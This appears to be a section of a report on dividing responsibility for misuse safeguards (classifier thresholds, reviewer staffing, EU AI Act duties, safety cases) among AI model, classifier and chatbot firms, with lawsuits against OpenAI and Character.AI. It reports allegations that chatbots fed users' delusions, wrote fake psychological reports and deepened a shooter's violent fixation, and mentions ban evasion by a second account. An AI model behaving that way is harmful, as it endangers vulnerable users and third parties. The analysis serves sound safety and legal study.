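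The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026. Anthropic ran the classifiers alongside the live service to see what they would have refused. The figure includes any correct refusals, so false refusals were at most 0.05% of traffic. They are probably more common in some subjects than in others. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A pharmacy's customers often ask about drugs and chemicals, so D might see a much higher rate than Anthropic's average and should measure it on its own customers' messages.

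In the last system, too, no single stage makes the decision. For exchanges that reach the second step, the system adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the larger classifier's. Suppose it blocks replies with a total above zero, the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −3. The total is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the reply goes through, although the probe alone would have stopped it. Whoever chose the weights made part of that decision, and D can discover their effect later only if the log contains both scores.

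Combining a probe with a separate classifier makes sense because they tend to make different mistakes. Their scores on recorded attempts were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers, so the combination should be less prone to the common-cause failures that weakened V's checker. But a probe works only with the model whose internal numbers it reads. C cannot build one for M's model without access to those numbers, and M has to retest the probe whenever it retrains the model.

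### One million conversations a day

Suppose D's chatbot grows to 1,000,000 conversations a day, and users seek harmful help in 100 of them. The output classifier catches 95 of those. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,900, which is about 1,000 harmless conversations. D therefore gets about 1,095 flags a day, and only 1 in 11 or 12 is correct.

D's reviewers can read 200 conversations a day, so 895 flags go unread. If they pick at random, they will miss about 78 of the 95 harmful conversations. Reading the highest-scoring conversations first would probably help, but someone has to decide on that order and check that it works.

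The threshold is the first decision. D might have these choices.

| Threshold | Harmful conversations caught | Harmful conversations missed | Harmless conversations flagged | Flags left unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 2 | 5,000 | 4,898 |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | 1,000 | 895 |
| High | 80 | 20 | 200 | 80 |

C can measure the first three columns of results, but those measurements don't determine which row D should choose. The choice depends on how bad it is to miss a harmful conversation, compared with turning away a customer who wanted to know whether two medicines can be taken together. The low threshold is less safe than the first three columns suggest. As the last column shows, reviewers reading at random would find only about 4 of the 98 harmful conversations, because most of what they read would be harmless.

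Staffing is also a safety decision because it determines how many flags get read. If each review takes five minutes and each reviewer works seven hours a day, 200 reviews take about 17 hours and need two or three people. Reading all 1,095 flags would take 91 hours and need about 13 people. Even at the 0.05% rate in Anthropic's test, D would get 500 flags a day and leave 300 unread.

What happens after a flag may matter most. If a flag blocks the reply immediately, D stops 95 harmful replies before anyone reads them, and the reviewers only have to decide what to do about the accounts. But D also refuses 1,000 requests a day from people who did nothing wrong. If a flag only adds the conversation to a queue, the harmful reply reaches the user, and the flag protects nobody unless a reviewer reads it. The flag may still be in D's records years later, and people have sued over conversations that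 a classifier had flagged.

Penalties that build up over time need particular care, because even a rule that sounds lenient can suspend most of D's heaviest users. A user who has ten harmless conversations a day will receive an average of 3.65 false flags a year. If D automatically suspends any account with three flags in a year, it will suspend about 71% of such users, assuming that false flags occur at random.

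At D, the engineers might set the threshold, customer service might hire the reviewers and the lawyers might decide when to suspend an account. Each could make a sensible choice that disrupts the others' plans. For example, the engineers might lower the threshold in a week when half the reviewers are on holiday. One named person should be responsible for all three decisions and have the authority to spend money on reviewers.

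### A safety case for the safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could argue that such a pipeline is safe enough. The developer's safeguards include refusal training, identity checks, input and output classifiers, account bans, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and daily updates. A person reviews the worst incidents and can report the user to the authorities.

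The argument starts with how long it takes to get harmful help from the system. A red team tries to get help with a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each success takes. A separate team measures how much time account bans add. The developer then estimates how many people would give up if it took that long.

An "uplift model" turns these estimates into a yearly amount of harm. In simplified form:

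added harm = attempts × damage per success × (chance of success with the guarded assistant − chance without any assistant)

Suppose 50 people a year attempt a serious crime, and each success causes €10 million of damage. Their chance of success is 1% without an assistant, 4% with an unguarded one and 1.5% with a guarded one. The unguarded assistant adds €15 million of harm a year, and the guarded one adds €2.5 million. If the developer's limit is €3 million, the guarded assistant is within it.

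However, the result depends heavily on guesses. If the chance without an assistant is really 0.8%, the guarded assistant adds €3.5 million and fails. Testing the classifier would not reveal this, because the estimate of that chance comes from experts' judgement about criminals. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that an uncertain model is generally better than none.

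They divide the argument into claims and give evidence for each, but assign nearly everything to "the developer" without naming an owner inside the firm. The last column below lists a suggested owner.

| Claim | Evidence in the paper | Suggested owner |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant does not raise the risk above the limit (C0) | All the claims below | The executive who approves the release |
| Only one route to this harm matters: novices getting help (C1) | Experts' reading of capability tests | The head of capability testing |
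| The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within a month (C2.1) | Written procedures | The executive who can restrict access |
| The tests do not understate the risk over the next month (C2.2) | Red-team results, the test of account bans and expert estimates | The head of safeguard testing, who should not also run the product |
| The current estimate is below the limit (C2.3) | The uplift model | The head of risk analysis |
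| The safeguards stay in place (C3) | Written procedures, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them | The head of operations |

The paper acknowledges that the one-month response time in C2.1 is arbitrary. In one simulation, all safeguards suddenly fail and the risk takes three months to pass the limit, so responding within a month is quick enough. But the argument doesn't work well for crimes that take days or need only a few answers. For those, a developer would have to stop the harm by other means or show that it can respond much faster.

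The paper's advice about the red team would help any integrator. Red team members should earn large sums for defeating the safeguards, own no shares in the company, and have at least the resources of the people they imitate.

However, none of the claims covers the human reviewers' capacity, so D could copy this safety case word for word and still leave 895 flags unread. The safety case needs another claim, such as "a person reads every flag above a stated score within 24 hours", and should use the daily backlog as the indicator that would show that claim to be false.

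C3 holds while one developer controls the service, but it is the claim most likely to fail when several firms are involved. If M gives its customers a setting that disables a classifier, or publishes the model for anyone to download, outsiders can remove the safeguards and the argument no longer applies.

### What the AI Act requires of each firm

The EU's AI Act places separate duties on the firm that makes a general-purpose model and the firm that builds a system from it. The Act calls both "providers". M is the provider of the model, and D will usually be the provider of the chatbot, because D puts it into service under its own name.

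The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the Act's duties and dates in July 2026.

| Duty | Date it applies |
|---|---|
| Model providers' documentation and information duties (Article 53) | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Ban on certain image and video systems that lack adequate safeguards (Article 5) | 2 December 2026 |
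| Supply-chain duties for high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants (Article 25) | 2 December 2027 |
| Supply-chain duties for high-risk AI in certain regulated products (Article 25) | 2 August 2028 |

*GPAI and Foundation Model Obligations*, a compliance guide from Sorena, gives the later date for older models. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

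Article 25 is the part of the Act most relevant to the dispute between R, L and V. But it covers only high-risk systems, and a chatbot that answers questions about delivery times is not high-risk. The Act also leaves cars mostly to vehicle approval rules, so Article 25 would not govern V's taxi.

Suppose, however, that D licenses a finished assistant from M and starts using it to rank job applicants. A firm that changes a system's purpose in this way becomes the provider of a high-risk system, according to the European Commission's online copy of the amended *Article 25*. D would also become the provider if it put its own name on a system that was already high-risk, or substantially modified one. M would no longer be the provider of that system, but would have to give D technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes.

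A duty like the last one would have required L to tell V about its simulations. But M can avoid such a duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its assistant into a high-risk system. Many suppliers will probably include this restriction in their terms, since they lose nothing by doing so. D should check for it before buying.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers. The agreement would cover C's classifier and must specify the information, technical access and other help that D needs to comply with the Act. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that the aim is to let firms that rely on others' components meet their own obligations. The Omnibus added fines for breaching these duties.

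If C gave its classifier away under a free and open-source licence, it would not need an agreement. The European Commission's *Recital 89* only encourages such developers to document their work. The open-source exception does not cover general-purpose models, so M would still need an agreement with D even if anyone could download its model. It is hard to see how M could sign one with every firm that downloads the model.

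In June 2026, the AI Office was still developing guidelines on supply-chain responsibilities and on what counts as a substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

### Duties that already apply to model providers

Whether or not D's chatbot is high-risk, M must document its model and give the documentation to the AI Office on request. The law firm Steptoe's guide *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that M must also give firms like D enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

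That wording does not mention a classifier's catch rate or threshold. M could describe its model accurately without telling D how well the safeguards around it perform on pharmacy questions. D should ask for those figures in its contract.

D will rarely take over M's duties by adapting the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that firms that modify a general-purpose model become its provider only in exceptional cases. D could therefore fine-tune M's model on old customer emails without becoming its provider. However, fine-tuning can weaken a model's trained refusals, so D should repeat the safeguard tests afterwards even if no law requires it.

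Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties, including testing and reporting serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice, whose Commitment 8 covers who does what inside the firm. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a provider must allocate: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. Those who hold them must get enough staff, money, information and computing power.

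For M's classifiers, a product executive could own the risk and choose the threshold, while a separate risk team measures how many conversations the classifiers miss or wrongly flag. Internal auditors could check that team's figures, and a board committee could oversee all three. The requirement for resources is especially useful here, because an executive who can't hire a thirteenth reviewer could be blamed for errors they had no means to prevent.

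Outsiders still know little about how well this works. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had and how they changed their practices afterwards. It also covers an open letter arguing that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify them. Consumer Reports made the same complaint about carmakers' safety cases.

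Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if they lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. The Omnibus lists refusal training and content classification among the possible measures. The firm that puts the system on the market has to provide the safeguards and correct reported misuse. A firm that only uses the system breaks the ban if it makes such material with it, including by getting round the safeguards.

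This division seems sensible, and lawmakers could extend it to other harms. It holds the firm that controls the design responsible for foreseeable misuse and the user responsible for deliberate misuse. It does not set a catch rate, so courts and regulators will have to decide what "adequate" means. Their standard should become stricter as classifiers improve, because the Omnibus ties adequacy to the state of the art.

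### The airline that blamed its chatbot

A firm can also owe its customers a duty of care when its chatbot gives them false information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page on the same website that contradicted this. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduction, but did not get it.

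Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty to take reasonable care that its information was accurate, and had failed to take that care. It also found that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

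The airline also relied on its contract terms, but this defence failed because it did not give the tribunal a copy of the relevant part. It offered no evidence of the correct fare either, and the tribunal accepted the figure Moffatt had heard on the phone. D should expect its defence to fail too if it blames C's classifier without producing the contract and the log.

The decision has limited weight as precedent. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court, and *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary by the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman, describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked, so the case may not have involved a language model. No supplier was a defendant, and the decision does not help D recover money from M.

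The tribunal applied a standard of reasonable care, which is less demanding for the firm than strict liability. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might win a similar case, although the tribunal did not say how much testing would be enough. In Europe, a customer like Moffatt would have to rely on national law, because the loss was purely financial.

A classifier trained to detect harmful content would not have helped Moffatt, because the reply was wrong but polite and harmless. A written rule would have been better. Whenever a customer asks about refunds, D's software could show the exact text of the refund policy instead of the model's summary. D should write that rule, because neither M nor C knows D's refund policy.

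### Four ways to divide the work

If one firm trains the model, builds the classifiers and runs the chatbot, customers and regulators know whom to approach. The firm still has to divide the work among its departments, and nobody outside will notice if it divides the work badly. Recording who is responsible for the classifiers' threshold therefore matters as much as it would between separate companies.

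When D adds C's classifier to M's model, D should own the threshold, because only D sees both the missed conversations and the customers it turns away. C's main duty is to report how the classifier performs at several thresholds and to warn D before an update. If an update shifts the scores slightly, D's unchanged threshold might flag 0.3% of harmless conversations instead of 0.1%. D would then have about 3,100 flags a day and still only enough staff to handle 200. C might consider the new version an improvement, and its own tests could support that view.

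D may have a good reason to switch off a safeguard that came with M's model. For example, a safeguard that blocks questions about overdoses could stop a frightened parent from getting advice. If D switches it off, D becomes responsible for whatever replaces it, and should test the replacement first. M should be responsible for how it lets D switch safeguards off. A reasonable design would require D to give a reason and name the person responsible, and would keep the safeguards against the worst harms switched on. If D's system were high-risk, switching off a safeguard might also count as a substantial modification, but D can't be sure without the AI Office's guidelines.

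If M publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, M can no longer read flags, ban accounts or force an update. M's last decision is whether to release the model, so someone must be responsible for that decision, and the model must be tested without a classifier. A firm that hosts the model for customers has to supply the missing stages. If someone runs it at home, there may be no reviewer, and the model's own training may be the only safeguard.

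The table assumes that a customer was harmed by the chatbot's reply. The entries are recommendations, except where the law already settles the point.

| | One firm runs everything | D adds C's classifier | D switches off M's safeguard | M releases open weights without a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the safeguards | A team separate from the product team | C on general data, D on its customers' messages | D, for whatever replaces the safeguard | M tests the bare model; each host tests its own safeguards |
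| Chooses the threshold | A named executive | D | D, including any decision to have none | Each host |
| Reads flags and acts on them | The firm | D | D, if anything still produces flags | Each host; nobody, if a person runs the model at home |
| Discloses known failures | The testing team tells the executive | M and C tell D | M warns D before the switch | M publishes them with the weights |
| Answers first to the customer | The firm | D | D | The host |
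| May have to share the cost | Normally nobody | C or M, if its component was defective | M, if it hid what the switch would do | M, if the model was defective and the release was commercial |

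## Lawsuits over conversations that a classifier had flagged

If D never reads the flag on a customer's conversation and that customer goes on to hurt someone, D's own records will show that its software had detected the danger. Plaintiffs make similar allegations in several lawsuits against OpenAI. By the start of September 2026, people had filed more than 30 suits against OpenAI and other AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harm involving chatbot users, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

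OpenAI trains the model, runs the classifiers and employs the reviewers, so these cases are mostly about which stage failed rather than which firm did. The failure could have been in detection, in the rule that links a flag to an action, in the model's reply or in human review. Most of what follows is allegation or defence, because judges have so far ruled mainly on preliminary questions.

### Raine: hundreds of flags and no action

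Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that its moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%, while the chat continued.

If that is right, detection worked, and the main fault was the lack of a rule requiring action on the flags. A rule that called in a human reviewer after the third message scoring above 90% would have taken effect with 20 such messages still to come. However, the scores show what OpenAI's systems detected at the time only if the software produced them while Adam was typing. If someone calculated them later from the saved chats, they would still show that detection was feasible.

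The parents also blame OpenAI's written policy. Their *First Amended Complaint*, by the law firm Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT originally had to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, OpenAI allegedly told it instead to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to end the conversation. In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care. The parents say Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April.

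The policy change did not necessarily cause that rise, since a teenager in growing distress might have written more anyway. There is also good reason to keep talking to someone in crisis, because a person who gets only a refusal may not look for help elsewhere. But the same reasoning supports bringing in a human when the classifier keeps flagging the conversation.

In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death and blamed Adam's misuse of it. It cited its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's consent and forbid users to ask for help harming themselves or to bypass safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

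The last point is the most useful to OpenAI because it concerns what the model did. The misuse defence is weaker because product liability law generally expects manufacturers to guard against foreseeable misuse, and a company that runs a self-harm classifier has clearly foreseen this kind of misuse. The terms may not help much either, since California generally lets minors disown their contracts.

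### Doe: an account shut and then restored

Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco in April for a woman suing as Jane Doe, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her ex-boyfriend's delusions and wrote fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues.

| Date | What Doe alleges |
|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | An automated system flags the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and OpenAI shuts it. He appeals, and OpenAI rejects the appeal the same day. |
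| 29 August 2025 | A human reviewer decides that shutting the account was a mistake, and OpenAI restores it with an apology. |
| 13 November 2025 | Doe reports the man to OpenAI as her stalker and asks it to ban him. |
| 14 November 2025 | OpenAI's support team calls her report "extremely serious and troubling". She hears nothing more. |
| January 2026 | Police arrest the man, who faces four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. |

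Doe mainly blames human review. One of her claims is negligent entrustment, which means supplying something dangerous to someone the supplier knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to a drunk friend. The claim fits a restored account better than an ordinary one because OpenAI had already cut off this man's access once.

Doe has little evidence about the reviewer so far. She did not have the man's chat logs and relied largely on emails he had copied to her. The email restoring his account came from "The OpenAI team" and did not explain who had made the decision or why. The complaint's introduction implies that the reviewer could see a conversation titled "Violence list expansion", but that title comes from a screenshot the man sent about four weeks later.

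The flag may have been a false alarm. The man wrote constantly about breathing and suffocation, which a weapons classifier could have misread. If so, the reviewer could have been right about the flag and still missed how unwell he was. OpenAI could also argue that it had no notice from a warning about mass-casualty weapons that he was stalking a former girlfriend.

Doe's own November report avoids that problem because it named the man, the victim and the danger. OpenAI needed a rule to show an employee the August flag whenever someone reported the same account. It should be possible to tell from the logs whether OpenAI had such a rule.

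### Tumbler Ridge: a ban but no call to the police

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. Weichel reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) that she got around the ban by opening a second account. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

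The dispute is mainly about what happened between the flag and the ban. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI has said it concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold for notifying police. The plaintiffs so blame that threshold, or how OpenAI applied it, rather than detection. The user's second account also suggests that a ban is a weak response to a dangerous person if it blocks only one login.

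Some plaintiffs blame the model's replies as well. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) describes a suit on behalf of a 12-year-old survivor alleging that ChatGPT deepened the shooter's fixation on violence. This allegation matters legally because it concerns what OpenAI's product did, as well as what the company failed to do.

Causation will be difficult to prove for the failure to call the police, because the plaintiffs would have to show that a report in June would probably have prevented a shooting eight months later. That depends on what the police would have found and what the law would have allowed them to do.

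| Stage | Raine | Doe | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Flagged 377 messages | Flagged the account | Flagged the account |
| Rule linking a flag to an action | No flag stopped the chat | Nobody acted on the later abuse report | The flag led to a ban but not to a police report |
| Model's reply | Kept engaging with his suicidal thoughts | Endorsed the man's delusions | Deepened the shooter's fixation |
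| Human review | Not the main allegation | An employee restored the account | The company rejected two reviewers' advice |

All the entries are the plaintiffs' allegations, although OpenAI accepts that it banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account.

### Why a working classifier can hurt the defence

A flag is evidence that the company knew about the danger. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a separate suit over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned. That argument is much harder to make about someone whose account the company had closed over conversations about gun violence.

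A company's knowledge matters most for claims of negligence and failure to warn, but it can also support punitive damages. In *Benavides*, the jury awarded them against Tesla after hearing that the company had recorded drivers misusing Autopilot. Flags can also help a design-defect claim, because they show that a safer design was feasible. If the company has already deployed the classifier, the plaintiff's expert only has to propose connecting it to something, such as a reviewer's queue.

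OpenAI's best reply is that a score is not the same as knowledge. Only about 9% of flags at D are correct, so a court that treated every flag as knowledge would usually be wrong about what D knew. Repeated flags are more informative. D's classifier flags 95% of harmful conversations but only 0.1% of harmless ones. If dangerous users have a harmful conversation every time and the classifier's mistakes are independent, a second flag on the user's next conversation raises the chance that the danger is real from 9% to about 99%. In practice the mistakes are not independent, since someone writing a novel about suicide could trigger the classifier every day for the same harmless reason.

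Whether a person read the flagged messages therefore matters a great deal. If two trained employees read the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages and judged the threat credible, OpenAI knew about the danger in the ordinary sense of "knew". If no employee saw the 377 flags in *Raine*, they are weaker evidence that the company knew, but stronger evidence that it should have had someone look.

### The case against liability for flags

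American law does not usually require people to control someone else's conduct or to warn potential victims. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychotherapist that he intended to kill a young woman. The therapist had the campus police detain him, but they released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients threaten. The facts resemble those alleged against OpenAI because, in both cases, one person recognised the danger and others decided that no further action was necessary.

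Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the Tumbler Ridge shooting, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users. McIntyre reports OpenAI's reply that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. This is true but may not settle the question, because courts have recognised duties in other special relationships. California's statute on therapists is a more serious obstacle because it limits their liability to serious threats against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs may struggle to show that the chats pointed to particular people, whereas Doe had identified herself to OpenAI by name.

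In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) argues that a duty to protect or warn would make the law clearer. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, acknowledges that predicting violence is one of the main difficulties. It also argues that a duty to warn is easier to justify because online conversations have weak privacy protection, since chatbot companies do not owe users the confidentiality that therapists owe patients. This argument helps plaintiffs, but people may tell a chatbot things because they expect nobody else to read them.

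How much privacy users lose depends heavily on what a flag triggers. If D reported every flag to the police, it would report about 1,000 harmless conversations a day. It could report far fewer by requiring a person to read the conversation first and limiting reports to credible threats of serious violence. The main US law on the privacy of electronic messages, the Stored Communications Act, already lets the providers it covers disclose messages when they believe in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury.

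Another objection is that acting on flags can restrict users' autonomy. Adults have good reasons to discuss death, write violent fiction or ask what an overdose does, and someone who is suicidal may lose a source of comfort if a flag closes their account. This is a good argument against automatic bans, but it is less persuasive against milder steps, such as showing the number of a crisis line. D could use a low threshold for those steps and a much higher one for calling the police. The objection is also weaker for a 16-year-old than for an adult.

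OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with its chatbot as it does books and video games. If a court agreed, the argument would protect the model's replies most. It would apply less naturally to claims about a reviewer's decision to restore an account or a manager's decision not to call the police, because those claims don't depend on the content of a reply.

The worry that liability would discourage monitoring deserves more attention. Suppose a court made D liable for harmful conversations that its software had flagged but nobody had read. There would be about 78 such conversations a day. D could reduce that number to zero by switching the classifier off, but its reviewers would then also miss the 17 harmful conversations they now find.

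Something similar happened in the early years of the internet. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court treated an online service as the publisher of its users' posts partly because it screened them. Another court had earlier ruled that a rival service, which did not screen its content, was not liable for it. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which protects online services that remove offensive material in good faith.

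Courts can reduce the problem without giving firms immunity by asking what a reasonable firm would have detected and acted on. If such a firm would have caught 95 harmful conversations a day, switching off the classifier would raise the number D must answer for from 78 to 95, and hiring reviewers would lower it. Negligence law already supports this approach, because it covers dangers a firm should have known about as well as those it knew about.

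### What the courts have ruled

An important early ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following conversations with a chatbot on the Character.AI app. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the mother's claims go forward. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. Under that approach, a system that flags a conversation but takes no action in response seems to have a design defect, while a claim based only on the wording of a reply would be harder to bring.

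Conway also wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the model's output is speech. The free-speech group FIRE criticises her analysis as cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. She was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she left room for a different answer later. Tech Justice Law's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) reports that the claims against Google, which the mother accused of contributing to the app's technology, also survived. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will rule on either question in this case.

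In April 2026, a federal judge in California, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. The suit alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusion that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss or pause the case because of a related one in state court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that Seeborg considered the differences between the cases significant. A failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. A self-harm flag might therefore be poor evidence that OpenAI knew a user threatened someone else.

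San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, coordinated *Raine* and eleven other California suits as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431, which puts them before one judge without merging them. OpenAI supported the move and Adam's father opposed it. The order paused all twelve suits until a trial judge took over. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that by August, Judge Ethan Schulman was in charge and had appointed a leadership team for the plaintiffs. MLex lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI.

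Governments are also suing. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that British Columbia has joined the Tumbler Ridge litigation and that eight US state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October.

OpenAI asked a federal court in California on 18 November to dismiss all 41 Tumbler Ridge suits and also tried to keep the shooter's chats sealed. In the latest ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the chats released on 8 December, apart from narrow redactions and the conversations about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. Her ruling was about secrecy and does not establish that OpenAI should have called the police.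 The release will soon let the public compare some of the allegations with the chats.

### What no court has decided

By early December 2026, there had been no reported verdict in any of these cases, and several questions were still open:

- Does a company know what its classifier has flagged if no employee has read it?
- Must a chatbot company warn the police or a potential victim, and how certain must it be first?
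- Does the First Amendment protect a chatbot's replies from product liability claims?
- Can terms of use defeat a claim when the company's own software detected the user breaking them?
- How should a jury divide fault between a company and a user who deliberately hurt someone?

The pending motion in the Tumbler Ridge cases could produce an early answer on the duty to warn. The question about unread flags will probably take longer, because the plaintiffs have to establish from OpenAI's records who at the company saw what.

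None of these rulings settles how D, M and C would share the cost if C's classifier flagged a customer, D's staff ignored the flag and M's model kept replying. C would have the easiest defence if it could prove that its warning reached D, so D should assume that C will keep a copy of every flag it sends.
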